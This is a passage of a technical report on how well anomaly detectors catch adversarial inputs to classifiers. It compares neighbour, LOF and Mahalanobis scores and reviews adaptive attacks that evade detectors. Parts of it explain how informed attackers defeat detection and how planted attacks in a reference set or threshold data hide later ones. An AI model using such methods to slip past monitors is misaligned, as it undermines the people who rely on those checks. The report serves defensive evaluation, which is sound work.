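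Many of these studies set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal images, then report the share of out-of-distribution images it accepts. The papers call this the false positive rate because they count normal images as the positives. This report calls it the miss rate to avoid confusion with false alarms.

### The number of neighbours

A density estimate based on k neighbours has a typical random error of about 1/√k, which is 32% for k = 10, 22% for k = 20 and 10% for k = 100. Small values of k therefore give noisy scores. Large values cause a different problem, which the table shows using the LOF of three new outputs in the earlier example, where the trusted outputs are 0, 1, 2, 100, 110 and 120.

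| k | Output 6 | Output 55 | Output 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 18.0 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Each group has only three members, so at k = 3 the third neighbour of every stored output is in the other group, and all the k-distances rise to about 100. The reachability distance replaces any shorter distance with these values, so the score effectively treats the two groups as one. The output 55, which is 45 away from the nearest trusted output, now looks slightly more normal than 130.

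Breunig and colleagues recommend computing LOF for a range of k values and keeping the highest score, because an average could dilute the score of a point that stands out only at some values of k. They start the range at 10 or more, since with fewer neighbours evenly spread points sometimes scored well above 1. Starting between 10 and 20 worked well on most of their data. The upper end should be the largest number of points that could be outliers together.

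That upper limit suits a search for outliers within one data set, and it is why Huang and colleagues had to raise k from 16 to 256 when altered pictures became common. A live detector doesn't store the attacks it is looking for, so its limit is the size of the smallest legitimate group. If the detector uses the highest of several scores, its threshold has to be set from scores calculated the same way, because taking the highest can raise the scores of normal inputs as well as attacks.

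Many researchers leave the number of neighbours, k, at scikit-learn's default of 20. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* does this for LOF on logits. Szyc and colleagues also use 20 and say that k makes a negligible difference on data sets as large as theirs, but they give no figures.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* has the most informative sweep. It scored inputs by their distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and tried ten values of k, from 1 to 5,000, on ImageNet. The best k was 1,000 when the reference set contained all of the roughly 1.3 million training images, and 10 when it contained a random 1% of them.

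In both cases k was about 0.08% of the reference set. This fits the density formula, because keeping k at a fixed proportion of the set gives the ball around a new point about the same radius at any set size. The default of 20 therefore covers a much wider neighbourhood in a set of 1,000 points than in a set of a million. But the same study chose different proportions for two datasets of 50,000 training images each, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100.

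There is less evidence on attacks. *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019) trained a small network to recognise FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW attacks from the nearest neighbours of an input. The AUC stopped changing as k rose to 50, and the paper concludes that the additional neighbours didn't help. Since that detector learns how to use its neighbours, it may be less sensitive to a poor k than a fixed formula.

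### Choosing k without examples of attacks

*Unity is strength* (2021) chooses k for a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality by taking the value with the best AUC on a validation set that includes adversarial examples. This is easy with labelled attacks, but the result can depend on the attack in the validation set, and a defender may have no examples of the attack they will face.

*Test-Time Learning for Outlier Detection* (Yang, Chen and Rahardja, 2026) gives an idea of how much such tuning can inflate a method's results. The method adds small random changes to copies of an input, scores all the copies and keeps the highest score. Its two settings are the number of copies and the size of the changes. With the best settings for each of 364 combinations of detector and data set, the mean AUC rose from 0.711 to 0.749. With one fixed pair of settings for all combinations, it rose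 only to 0.712, so nearly all of the gain came from using the correct labels to choose the settings.

A defender with no example attacks can follow Breunig and colleagues and scan a range of k values. The defender can also make artificial anomalies, for example by leaving one class out of the reference set and checking how well each k separates it from the rest. This favours values of k that detect unfamiliar classes, which may not be the best values for detecting an attack, but it can reveal a k that is larger than a legitimate group. A third check uses only trusted data and compares how different values of k rank held-out inputs. If the ranking changes a lot between k = 20 and k = 30, the scores are too noisy to use at either value.

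### What each distance discards

Suppose a three-class model outputs the logits (10, 0, 0) for a trusted input, (5, 0, 0) for a new input A, and (10, 4, 0) for a new input B. Whether A or B is more unusual depends on the distance measure.

| Measure | A | B | More unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 5 | 4 | A |
| Manhattan distance | 5 | 4 | A |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 0.07 | B |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 4 | B |
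| Top-class probability | 0.987 | 0.997 | A |

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. It accounts for the size of every difference but treats all directions alike, so a change of 4 counts the same in a logit that usually varies a lot as in one that barely varies.

Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between features, so it gives more weight to many small changes than Euclidean distance does. If 1,000 features each move by 0.1, the Manhattan distance is 100 and the Euclidean distance is about 3.2. If a single feature moves by 10, both distances are 10. The first change is therefore larger than the second by Manhattan distance but smaller by Euclidean distance. *DeepSafe* (2017) cites earlier research to justify using Manhattan distance for data with many dimensions, but applies it to a network's inputs, not its outputs.

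Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. It ignores their magnitude, so A and (1, 0, 0) are both at distance 0 from the trusted input, even though the top-class probability is only 0.58 for (1, 0, 0) and 0.9999 for the trusted input. On logits, cosine distance therefore discards much of the information in the model's confidence.

The Mahalanobis row assumes that the trusted logits are centred on (10, 0, 0) and vary independently, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in the first logit and 1 in the others. A drop of 5 in the first logit is therefore only two standard deviations, while a rise of 4 in the second is four standard deviations. Mahalanobis distance discards the individual stored points and any structure that a centre and a covariance matrix can't describe.

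Class probabilities don't change when the same amount is added to every logit, and they compress large differences between logits. For example, B's second logit has risen from 0 to 4, but B's top-class probability has fallen by less than 0.003.

An attacker can exploit each of these losses. With cosine distance, the attacker can scale all the numbers in the list up or down together without changing the distance. With Mahalanobis distance, moving the output in the directions in which trusted outputs vary most adds little to the distance. Which weakness is more dangerous depends on the directions in which attacks move the outputs, which the example doesn't show.

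### Normalising the features

Normalisation divides each feature vector by its length, so every vector has length 1. Euclidean distance between normalised vectors gives the same order of neighbours as cosine distance, because its square is twice the cosine distance.

Scaling all feature vectors to the same length before measuring distances can have a very large effect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, it lowered the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted from about 99% to 38% on ImageNet. The paper's explanation is that normal images produced longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones did. Doubling the length of two vectors doubles the distance between them, so normal images could look far apart even when their vectors pointed in similar directions.

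Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found a related problem with Mahalanobis distance. They computed it as Lee and colleagues do, with one centre per class and a shared covariance matrix. If the features of a class followed a normal distribution with that matrix, their lengths would vary little, as in the thin shell described earlier. In the SwinV2-B network, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes.

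The shared matrix describes an average spread, which was too wide for some classes and too narrow for others, so inputs whose feature vectors had small norms got low scores whether they were familiar or not. Detection got worse when Müller and Hein scaled down the feature vectors of unfamiliar images, and improved when they scaled them up.

Normalising the features made the spreads of SwinV2-B's classes more similar and weakened the link between feature length and score. It also reduced the average miss rate across 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images from 42.5% to 34.9%, though results differed widely between networks. The k-nearest-neighbour distance in the table also uses normalised features.

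| Network | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis | k-nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% | 54.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 67.8% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 47.0% |
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5% | 34.9% | 48.9% |

Normalisation made Mahalanobis distance worse on only three of the 44 networks. Two of them are vision transformers trained with "augreg", a mix of data augmentation and regularisation, and their features already had lengths close to what a normal distribution predicts. A defender can check feature lengths without attack examples, by plotting the lengths of the trusted features and comparing them with lengths simulated from the fitted centres and matrix.

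The gain was similar on CIFAR-100, where the average miss rate over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. It was especially clear on images that should be easy to reject. Müller and Hein tested 17 sets of synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours, and counted a failure whenever the miss rate was 10% or more. On three networks, Mahalanobis distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the sets without normalisation and on none with it. This matters for some tampered inputs too, because a covered camera produces a nearly uniform picture.

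Normalisation could have the opposite effect on adversarial examples. An attack that aims for high confidence may push the features unusually far in the direction of the wrong class. Normalisation discards that distance and keeps only the direction, which the attacker chose to imitate. Neither study tested this, so a defender would have to measure detection both with and without normalisation.

### Mahalanobis distance, LOF and plain neighbour distance

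Szyc and colleagues argued in 2021 that Mahalanobis distance is unreliable in high dimensions. In their simulation, the normal data formed two round clusters and the outliers formed a third. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 training points per class, Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing, while LOF had an AUC above 0.8.

The simulation is close to a worst case for Mahalanobis distance because the covariance matrix covers 1,000 dimensions but is estimated from only 1,000 points. Those points vary around their mean in at most 999 directions, so the matrix has no reliable inverse. The shared matrix of Lee and colleagues would use the points of all classes, which on CIFAR-10 means 50,000 points.

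LOF had a smaller advantage on real images. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images caught when the detector accepts 95% of normal ones. The last column shows results for a variant of LOF that uses cosine distance and a separate model for each class.

| Normal and unfamiliar images | Network | Mahalanobis | LOF | LOF, cosine and per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ResNet-101 | 53.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% |
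| ImageNet and ImageNet-2010 | ResNet-101 | 71.6% | 74.5% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-2010 | EfficientNet-B3 | 91.8% | 91.1% | 77.8% |

On easier pairs, such as CIFAR-10 and house numbers, all three methods caught about 99% or more. The variant helped slightly on CIFAR-10 but hurt results on ImageNet. It changes both the distance and the separation by class, so we can't tell from the results which change caused these effects.

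LOF did worse than plain k-nearest-neighbour distance in two studies. On CIFAR-10 features from a contrastively trained network, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* reports a miss rate of 40% for LOF and 11% for the k-nearest-neighbour distance, with AUCs of 0.935 and 0.979. In the study by Yang and colleagues, LOF had a mean AUC of 0.67 over 26 general data sets and the k-nearest-neighbour distance had 0.77, both with default settings. LOF adjusts for local density, which helps when legitimate groups differ in density. When they don't, the adjustment adds a second noisy estimate. This extra noise may explain the results, although neither study tested that.

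Neither plain neighbour distance nor Mahalanobis distance is consistently better. On a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, the 2022 study reports average ImageNet miss rates of 55% for neighbour distance and 87% for Mahalanobis distance. It also found that the features of each class failed a statistical test of normality. But Müller and Hein report the opposite order for a different ResNet-50 and for the average of their 44 networks. The order can also change with the images, even on one network. On a CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance missed 9% of house numbers and neighbour distance missed 28%, but on pictures of places Mahalanobis distance missed 84% and neighbour distance 48%.

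A test from May 2026 seems to favour an elaborate form of Mahalanobis distance. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports mean AUCs on CIFAR-10 of 0.679 for plain Mahalanobis distance, 0.897 for the cosine distance to the k-th neighbour, and 0.948 for a new method. This method normalises features from two layers, computes a Mahalanobis distance, and passes it and two other scores to a small network.

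Some of that lead has other causes. The test used three kinds of unfamiliar images, and Ray had trained the small network on other examples of two of them, house numbers and random noise. On the third kind, pictures from CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.908 for the new method and 0.849 for cosine neighbours. The rival scores also used a weaker classifier, which labelled 87% of normal images correctly, compared with 93% for the new method's classifier.

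The choice of score hardly mattered in the tests on quirky language models, but it mattered more in the jailbreak tests of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues. The ranking of scores on out-of-distribution images is a reasonable first guess for attacks, but the scores still need to be tested on attacks directly.

### Separation by predicted class

Comparing an input only with examples of its predicted class should help more against attacks, such as a panda image altered so that the model labels it a gibbon, than against unfamiliar images. An unfamiliar image has no true class in the reference set, so restricting the comparison should make less difference.

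Separating the reference set by class also leaves fewer examples to search for neighbours. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but 5,000 per class, and ImageNet has about 1,300 per class. If the number of neighbours, k, should be a roughly constant share of the set, it has to fall in proportion. A rare class may have too few examples for any reasonable k.

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, measured the effect of class information separately. Their basic score is the distance to the k-th neighbour among the logits of the training examples, with k = 5 for MNIST and k = 10 for CIFAR-10. They report similar performance over a range of values. A second version uses the distance to the k-th neighbour within each class:

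score = overall distance + distance to the closest class − average distance to the other classes

Suppose two inputs both have an overall distance of 3 and a distance of 3 to the closest class. The other classes are on average 12 away from the first input, so its score is 3 + 3 − 12 = −6. They are on average only 5 away from the second, so its score is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. The second input looks more suspicious because it lies between classes.

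On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training examples, the class terms raised the mean AUC from 0.818 to 0.903, but the highest logit alone gave 0.907 without a reference set. The class terms may mostly restore information about the model's confidence, which the basic distance leaves out. If so, they will help detect low-confidence mistakes but may worsen detection of attacks designed to cause confident ones, because the outputs from those attacks lie far from every class except the wrong one.

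### Which layer to use

Using several layers instead of one has helped in most comparisons. Szyc and colleagues ran LOF on an EfficientNet-B3 with ImageNet as the normal data and ImageNet-2010 as the unfamiliar data. Combining layers caught 91% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 69% for the last feature layer alone. On the easier Places365 data, the figures were 99.95% and 98.2%. The weights for combining the layers came from examples of unfamiliar images, so the combined-layer results depend partly on information a defender may not have.

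Ray found a smaller benefit, with an AUC of 0.937 using features from two layers and 0.927 using the last layer alone. The AUC had a standard deviation of about 0.009 across five repetitions of the two-layer version, so a difference of 0.01 between single runs could be due to chance.

If only one layer is available, the last one before the logits seems a better choice than a more compressed representation. In contrastive training, a small extra network called the projection head compresses the features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* found that the 2,048 features before the head worked better than the 128 after it on all its test data. With any single layer, though, an attacked input's features may already resemble those of the wrong class at that layer.

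### How many trusted outputs to store

Shrinking the reference set often worsens detection only slightly. In the 2022 ImageNet tests with contrastive training, keeping a random 1% of the stored features raised the miss rate only from 38.5% to 39.2%, with k reduced in proportion. Devos and colleagues found similarly stable results for tree ensembles with 10% of the reference set. Both experiments used random subsets of large sets, so they don't show that any small set will work.

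In Ma and colleagues' tests on real attacks, their local-dimension detector did better with batches of 1,000 normal images than with the usual 100, which suggests that a larger reference set can help. They leave a full study of the trade-off between detection performance and computing time to later work.

Raina and Schmah began with small sets. The table gives the mean AUC for distinguishing MNIST digits from four kinds of unfamiliar images. For the last column, they averaged the logits of 500 versions of the network, drawn from a Bayesian model of its weights.

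| Training examples | Neighbour distance | With class terms | With class terms and averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.860 | 0.849 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.938 |
| 5,000 | 0.922 | 0.940 | 0.964 |

Detection mostly improved with more examples, but the same examples also trained the classifier. The ordinary network's accuracy rose from 84% with the smallest set to 97% with the largest. A better classifier may account for much of the improvement in detection, so these figures don't show how many points the neighbour search itself needs.

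### Contamination

If attacks are mistaken for harmless inputs and their outputs are added to the reference set, similar attacks can look ordinary. Suppose that in the worked example the outputs 30, 31 and 32 came from unnoticed attacks, and the detector stored them as trusted. A new attack with the output 33 would have a LOF of 18.4 against the clean set but only 1.17 against the contaminated set, the same as the ordinary output 130.

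For neighbour-based scores, the number of attacks in the reference set matters more than their share of it. If k stored attacks are close together, the k-th nearest neighbour of a new attack of the same kind is also an attack, so the distance is small and the new attack gets a low score. With k = 20, twenty such attacks are enough to cause this, even among a million trusted outputs.

Mahalanobis distance degrades more gradually. In a set of 1,000 stored values with a standard deviation of 1, replacing 20 with attacks that lie 10 units from the centre still leaves a new attack at the same place with a score of 5.7. Replacing 100 lowers the score to 2.9, because the stored attacks inflate the measured spread.

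Experiments on mixed data also show that LOF is vulnerable to outliers in the reference set. On Yang and colleagues' artificial data set, which had 64 outliers for every 100 normal points, LOF with k = 40 had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. On a set of breast cancer records, 35% of them outliers, LOF had an AUC of 0.40, while the k-nearest-neighbour distance had an AUC of 0.98. Few reference sets would be that contaminated. Huang and colleagues studied much lower rates of contamination and found that altered pictures still had sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones.

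Attacks among the inputs used to set the threshold cause a separate problem by raising it. Suppose 1,000 supposedly trusted inputs include 20 attacks, and all 20 score higher than any normal input. A threshold at the tenth-highest score then falls in the middle of the attacks' scores and misses about half of later attacks. With 100 attacks among the 1,000 inputs, it misses about 90%. The observed false alarm rate would be close to zero in both cases, so an operator could easily conclude that the detector was working well.

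### Drift

Normal inputs also change over time, for example when a camera ages or customers start asking about something new. Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the threshold gives 1% false alarms. A rise of half a standard deviation in the average score increases the false alarm rate to 3.4%, and a rise of a full standard deviation increases it to 9.2%. These figures are calculated from the Gaussian assumption, not measured on a deployed detector. Johnston and colleagues deliberately created this kind of shift in their tests by moving from easy to hard questions.

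An operator can notice drift by tracking the number of alarms each day. If 10,000 normal inputs a day produce 100 false alarms on average, chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 10 either way. A day with 150 alarms therefore means something has changed, although the count doesn't show whether the cause is the users, the equipment or an attacker.

Adding recent inputs to the reference set keeps it current but can also let attacks into it. Inputs that a person has checked, or that come from a source an attacker can't reach, are safer. Updating the model requires rebuilding the whole reference set, because the stored outputs and features came from the old version and their distances to the new version's are meaningless.

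### How many trusted inputs a threshold needs

Setting a threshold requires only normal data, but a low false positive rate requires a lot of it. The simplest rule is to use the highest score among n trusted inputs that are not in the reference set. A new normal input's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(n + 1) on average. 99 trusted inputs are therefore enough for an average false positive rate of 1%.

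An operator has only one reference set, and its false-alarm rate can be higher than the average over all possible sets. If the threshold is the highest score among n normal inputs, the false-alarm rate exceeds 1% only when all n score below the level that 1% of normal inputs exceed. The chance of this is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299, so with 299 inputs an operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1%.

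| Target rate of false alarms | Enough on average | Enough for 95% confidence | Enough for an accurate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 1,000,000 |

The first two columns of sample sizes use the highest score as the threshold, which is usually stricter than necessary. With 299 inputs, the true rate averages only 0.33%, and the detector misses attacks that a lower threshold would catch. The last column allows for 100 trusted inputs above the threshold, which usually keeps the true rate within about 20% of the target.

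Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class multiplies the number of inputs needed. With ten classes and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, estimating the rate accurately takes about 10,000 inputs per class, or 100,000 in all. The inputs also have to be independent. A thousand consecutive frames from one video are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer than a thousand inputs.

Published miss rates at 95% acceptance correspond to the first row of the table. At that acceptance rate, even a detector with an excellent miss rate rejects one normal input in twenty.

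### The choices compared

| Choice | Effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbours | The best k rose from 10 to 1,000 when the reference set grew a hundredfold | One detailed sweep on unfamiliar images; on attacks, one sweep up to k = 50 |
| Type of distance | The order of Mahalanobis and neighbour distance changes with the network and the images; LOF often trails neighbour distance | Many tests on unfamiliar images, with conflicting results; few on attacks |
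| Normalised features | Average miss rate of Mahalanobis distance down from 42.5% to 34.9%; a much larger gain for neighbour distance on one network | Strong for unfamiliar images; could help or harm against attacks |
| Comparison by class | AUC up from 0.818 to 0.903 with logits; mixed results with LOF | Moderate for unfamiliar images; a good argument, but no isolated test, for attacks |
| Several layers | 91% of unfamiliar images caught instead of 69% in one test | Moderate, because examples of unfamiliar images set the weights |
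| Size of the reference set | Keeping 1% raised the miss rate by 0.7 points; larger batches helped to detect attacks by local dimension | Good for large sets; weak for small ones |
| Contamination | About k similar attacks in the reference set can hide later ones from a neighbour-based score | Calculation, supported by tests on heavily mixed data |
| Drift | A shift of half a standard deviation raises false alarms from 1% to 3.4% | Calculation only |
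| Inputs for the threshold | 299 for 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1%; 10,000 for an accurate rate | Mathematically exact or nearly so, if inputs are independent and normal use does not change |

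## Tests against an attacker who knows the detector

An attacker may be able to study a detector before trying to evade it, but fixed attacks don't use what the attacker could learn. In an adaptive attack, the attacker looks for an input that fools the model and also gets an ordinary anomaly score.

### What the attacker may know

Security researchers usually distinguish three levels of knowledge.

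| Level | What the attacker knows about the detector |
|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including the stored data and the threshold |
| Grey-box | Part of it, for example the type of score and its settings but not the fitted values |
| Black-box | Nothing about its inner workings |

The same labels also describe what an attacker knows about the model, which causes confusion. Most of the attacks on image classifiers described above used full access to the classifier but were not designed to evade the detector. A paper can therefore accurately report success against white-box attacks even if its detector was never tested against an adaptive attack.

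*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows the whole defence, because defenders can't count on keeping an algorithm secret. Security researchers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after a work of 1883. A small secret, like an encryption key, is acceptable if the defender can easily replace it and outsiders can't work it out by using the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets both conditions. A reference set is a poorer secret, because replacing it takes new trusted inputs, and anyone who can see which inputs the detector rejects learns something about the set.

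### Why a high AUC on fixed attacks says little

AUC measures how well a detector performs on attacks picked at random from one collection, but an attacker can choose which inputs to send. Suppose a detector misses 5% of the inputs from some fixed attack, and the attacker can check attempts on a copy of the detector before sending any. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64% after 20 attempts and 95% after 60. An attacker who also uses knowledge of the score should need fewer attempts.

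Carlini and colleagues note that random testing can miss a rare failure that an attacker would search for directly. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. They consider resistance to attackers who don't know about the detector a bare minimum that in no way suggests resistance to attackers who do.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and found that attackers who knew how a detector worked could get past all ten. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* circumvented all thirteen defences it re-examined, although their developers had already tested them for robustness.

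### How far familiar scores fall

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured how four familiar kinds of score perform when the attacker targets each one. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, which contains larger photographs in ten classes. The last row of the table shows their own detector, the verifier.

| Score | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, SVHN | AUC, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.027 | 0.091 | 0.016 |
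| Energy, which combines all the logits | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.012 |
| Mahalanobis distance, simplified | 0.006 | 0.162 | 0.118 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.370 |
| Verifier | 0.791 | 0.808 | 0.799 |

The four familiar scores mostly ranked attacked images as less unusual than clean ones. Reversing the scores wouldn't help for long, because an informed attacker would know about the reversal and could adapt to it. At a false positive rate of 5%, none of the four caught more than 2.4% of the attacks.

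Lee and colleagues' full Mahalanobis detector had AUCs above 0.9 against fixed attacks on a similar CIFAR-10 network. The simpler version in the table ignores how features vary together, so the attacker's knowledge may not account for the whole difference.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, provides a cleaner comparison by testing the same detector against both kinds of attacker. The tampered images have been changed so much that people can't recognise them, but the classifier still confidently assigns them their original label. In a pilot study, five people recognised only 9% of CIFAR-10 images changed about as much as those in this comparison.

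A Mahalanobis detector with a false positive rate of 5% flagged all of the attacked images when the attacker ignored the detector. When the attacker took it into account, the detector flagged none, and at least 99% of the attacks still worked. The detection rate of a second detector, fitted to separate data, also fell from 100% to zero, so the attacker needed to know only the type of score and not the fitted values.

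One version of the detector, which uses a separate covariance matrix for each class, at first seemed to withstand the informed attacker. Borji traced this to a threshold set on the same data used to fit the detector, which made the actual false positive rate 77%. With a threshold set on held-out images, this version also failed to withstand the attacker.

### A verifier trained on informed attacks

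Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier is a second neural network that starts as a copy of the classifier. It then trains on manipulated images chosen to challenge both networks, while the classifier stays unchanged. The anomaly score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's answer. If the classifier labels an image "gibbon" and the verifier assigns that class a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. The detector needs no reference set because it compares the outputs of the two networks.

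The next table shows how many informed attacks the verifier caught. One kind of attack could change each colour value by at most 8/255. The other could make any change with an overall length of at most 3.0.

| Data and limit | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value | 0.791 | 22% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, overall length | 0.645 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN, each value | 0.808 | 25% | 42% |
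| SVHN, overall length | 0.715 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10, each value | 0.799 | 29% | 47% |
| STL-10, overall length | 0.879 | 47% | 62% |

The AUC in the second row is better than guessing, but at a 5% false positive rate the verifier caught fewer attacks than it would have by flagging 5% of images at random.

Image size may explain why the second limit caused trouble on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but not on STL-10. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an overall length of only 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allows larger changes. A full-size STL-10 image has 27,648 values, so the same change has a length of 5.2, which makes the limit of 3.0 stricter. The verifier had also been trained only on attacks that limit the change to each value.

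Training on informed attacks accounts for nearly all of the verifier's success. Without it, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010 in a comparison of the components. The "signatures" in the paper's subtitle are activation patterns that guide the choice of training images. Leaving them out slightly improved detection, raising the mean AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.791 to 0.832, but lowered the verifier's accuracy on normal images.

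The verifier, with its usual thresholds, missed between 51% and 57% of the attacks even under the limit it had trained for. These modest results are plausible because, by Tramèr's reduction, a near-perfect detector would imply an exceptionally robust classifier.

### BAARD and its three checks

*BAARD* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from chemistry, where software that predicts the properties of compounds rejects any compound too unlike those it learned from. Its detector makes three checks and, for images, uses the classifier's hidden features.

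1. **Is the input typical?** The detector measures how many standard deviations each feature lies from the average for the predicted class, and keeps the largest value.
2. **Do similar examples of the predicted class exist?** It draws 1,000 training examples of that class and averages the angular distance to the five nearest.
3. **Do the neighbours agree with the prediction?** It draws 5,000 training examples of any class, finds the 100 nearest, and compares the model's probability for the predicted class with its probabilities for those neighbours.

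Suppose the model labels a doctored image of a panda "gibbon" with probability 0.98. If the probabilities it gives "gibbon" for the 100 neighbours have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the third score is (0.98 − 0.10) / 0.20 = 4.4. A logistic regression trained on both normal and manipulated examples combines the three scores.

The table gives results for fixed attacks on CIFAR-10. APGD is an improved version of PGD. "Small" changes are the smallest that fooled the undefended classifier at least 95% of the time, and "large" ones leave visible traces. "Noise test" is the method of Roth and colleagues. "Caught" is the share of attacks detected at a false positive rate of 5%.

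| Attack | BAARD, AUC | BAARD, caught | Noise test, AUC | Noise test, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, limit on each value, small | 0.816 | 35% | 0.980 | 95% |
| APGD, limit on each value, large | 1.000 | 100% | 0.674 | 0.2% |
| APGD, limit on overall length, small | 0.702 | 16% | 0.972 | 96% |
| APGD, limit on overall length, large | 0.992 | 96% | 0.809 | 2.6% |
| CW | 0.890 | 85% | 0.961 | 83% |

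BAARD and the noise test have opposite weaknesses, so an attacker who knew only which one was in use could choose a size of change that it detects poorly. On MNIST, BAARD was more consistent, catching between 61% and 93% of the attacks.

Chang and colleagues also designed a white-box attack on BAARD. They report that it fooled the classifier and got past the first or third check, but not all three together, and conclude that BAARD withstands it. But they present these results only as curves of AUC against the size of the change, and give no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. The verifier's results show that AUC can be a poor guide to that rate. On CIFAR-10, an attacker may not need to know about BAARD, because 84% of the small changes limited in overall length got past it in the fixed test.

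### MeetSafe and a test that was too easy

MeetSafe, a 2025 detector, is designed to make density scores work with the many hidden features of an image classifier. It starts with a random pool of up to 500 features and keeps the ten that FGSM attacks disturb most. It then uses k = 8 to compute the local reachability density, the quantity LOF compares between a point and its neighbours. To reduce noise, it averages this density over random subsets of the ten features.

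The detector's other two scores, feature squeezing and whitening, are older. Whitening checks for unusual variation in directions in which normal images vary little. MeetSafe models how the three scores are distributed on normal images and flags an image if its combination of scores is rarer than those of about 90% of normal images.

The detector's developers report the following accuracies against a white-box attack on it. These accuracies cover normal and manipulated images together, so guessing would give about 0.5 if there were equal numbers of each.

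| Data and network | Ordinary CW attack | White-box attack on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.958 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 0.803 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.818 | 0.745 |
| STL-10, ResNet-50 | 0.574 | 0.544 |

If half of the images were manipulated, an accuracy of 0.745 means that the detector succeeded on at most 59% of the attacks, because it accepts at least 90% of normal images. For STL-10 the figure is at most 19%, although another table gives a higher accuracy of 0.619. Attacks that failed to fool the classifier are also counted as successes, so the detector may have caught a smaller share.

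In the first two rows, the informed attack did worse than the ordinary one. An attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so this result suggests that the informed attack was poorly tuned. Carlini and colleagues list this comparison among their checks. Whitening alone also scored 0.792 in the white-box test on CIFAR-10, although the 2017 re-evaluation had found that whitening doesn't withstand informed attackers. MeetSafe's results are therefore an optimistic estimate of its resistance.

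The attacks in this test were still strong enough that kernel density, local dimension and Mahalanobis distance caught almost none of them on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. MeetSafe's LOF-based density score had an accuracy of only 0.516 by itself on CIFAR-10, so most of MeetSafe's apparent resistance there must come from its other parts or from combining the parts.

### Simple models as a second opinion

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) trained simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees to imitate a neural classifier. They expected changes designed for the neural network to affect these surrogates differently. They tried three rules for flagging an input: the surrogates predict a different class from the classifier, their probabilities differ too much from the classifier's, or their confidence is too low.

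In the adaptive test, the attacker knew everything about the classifier but had only grey-box knowledge of the detector. They knew which surrogates the detector used and how the defender had trained them, but had to train their own copies on similar data. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each rule caught.

| Rule | MNIST, fixed | MNIST, adaptive | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, adaptive |
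|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different class | 91% | 74% | 76% | 69% |
| Different probabilities | 92% | 17% | 88% | 51% |
| Low confidence | 89% | 89% | 82% | 72% |

The rule with the highest detection rate against fixed attacks did worst against the adaptive attack on both data sets, so results on fixed attacks were a poor basis for choosing a rule.

The adaptive figures come from about 100 images each, so a rate of 70% could be off by about nine percentage points. Feldsar and colleagues also used only one kind of attack and acknowledge that another kind could be adapted to their detector. Their results depend on the attacker's copies being imperfect. In Borji's experiment, the attacker did just as well without the fitted values, although the two detectors were fitted to data from the same source.

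### What a convincing test requires

An adaptive test should meet at least four conditions.

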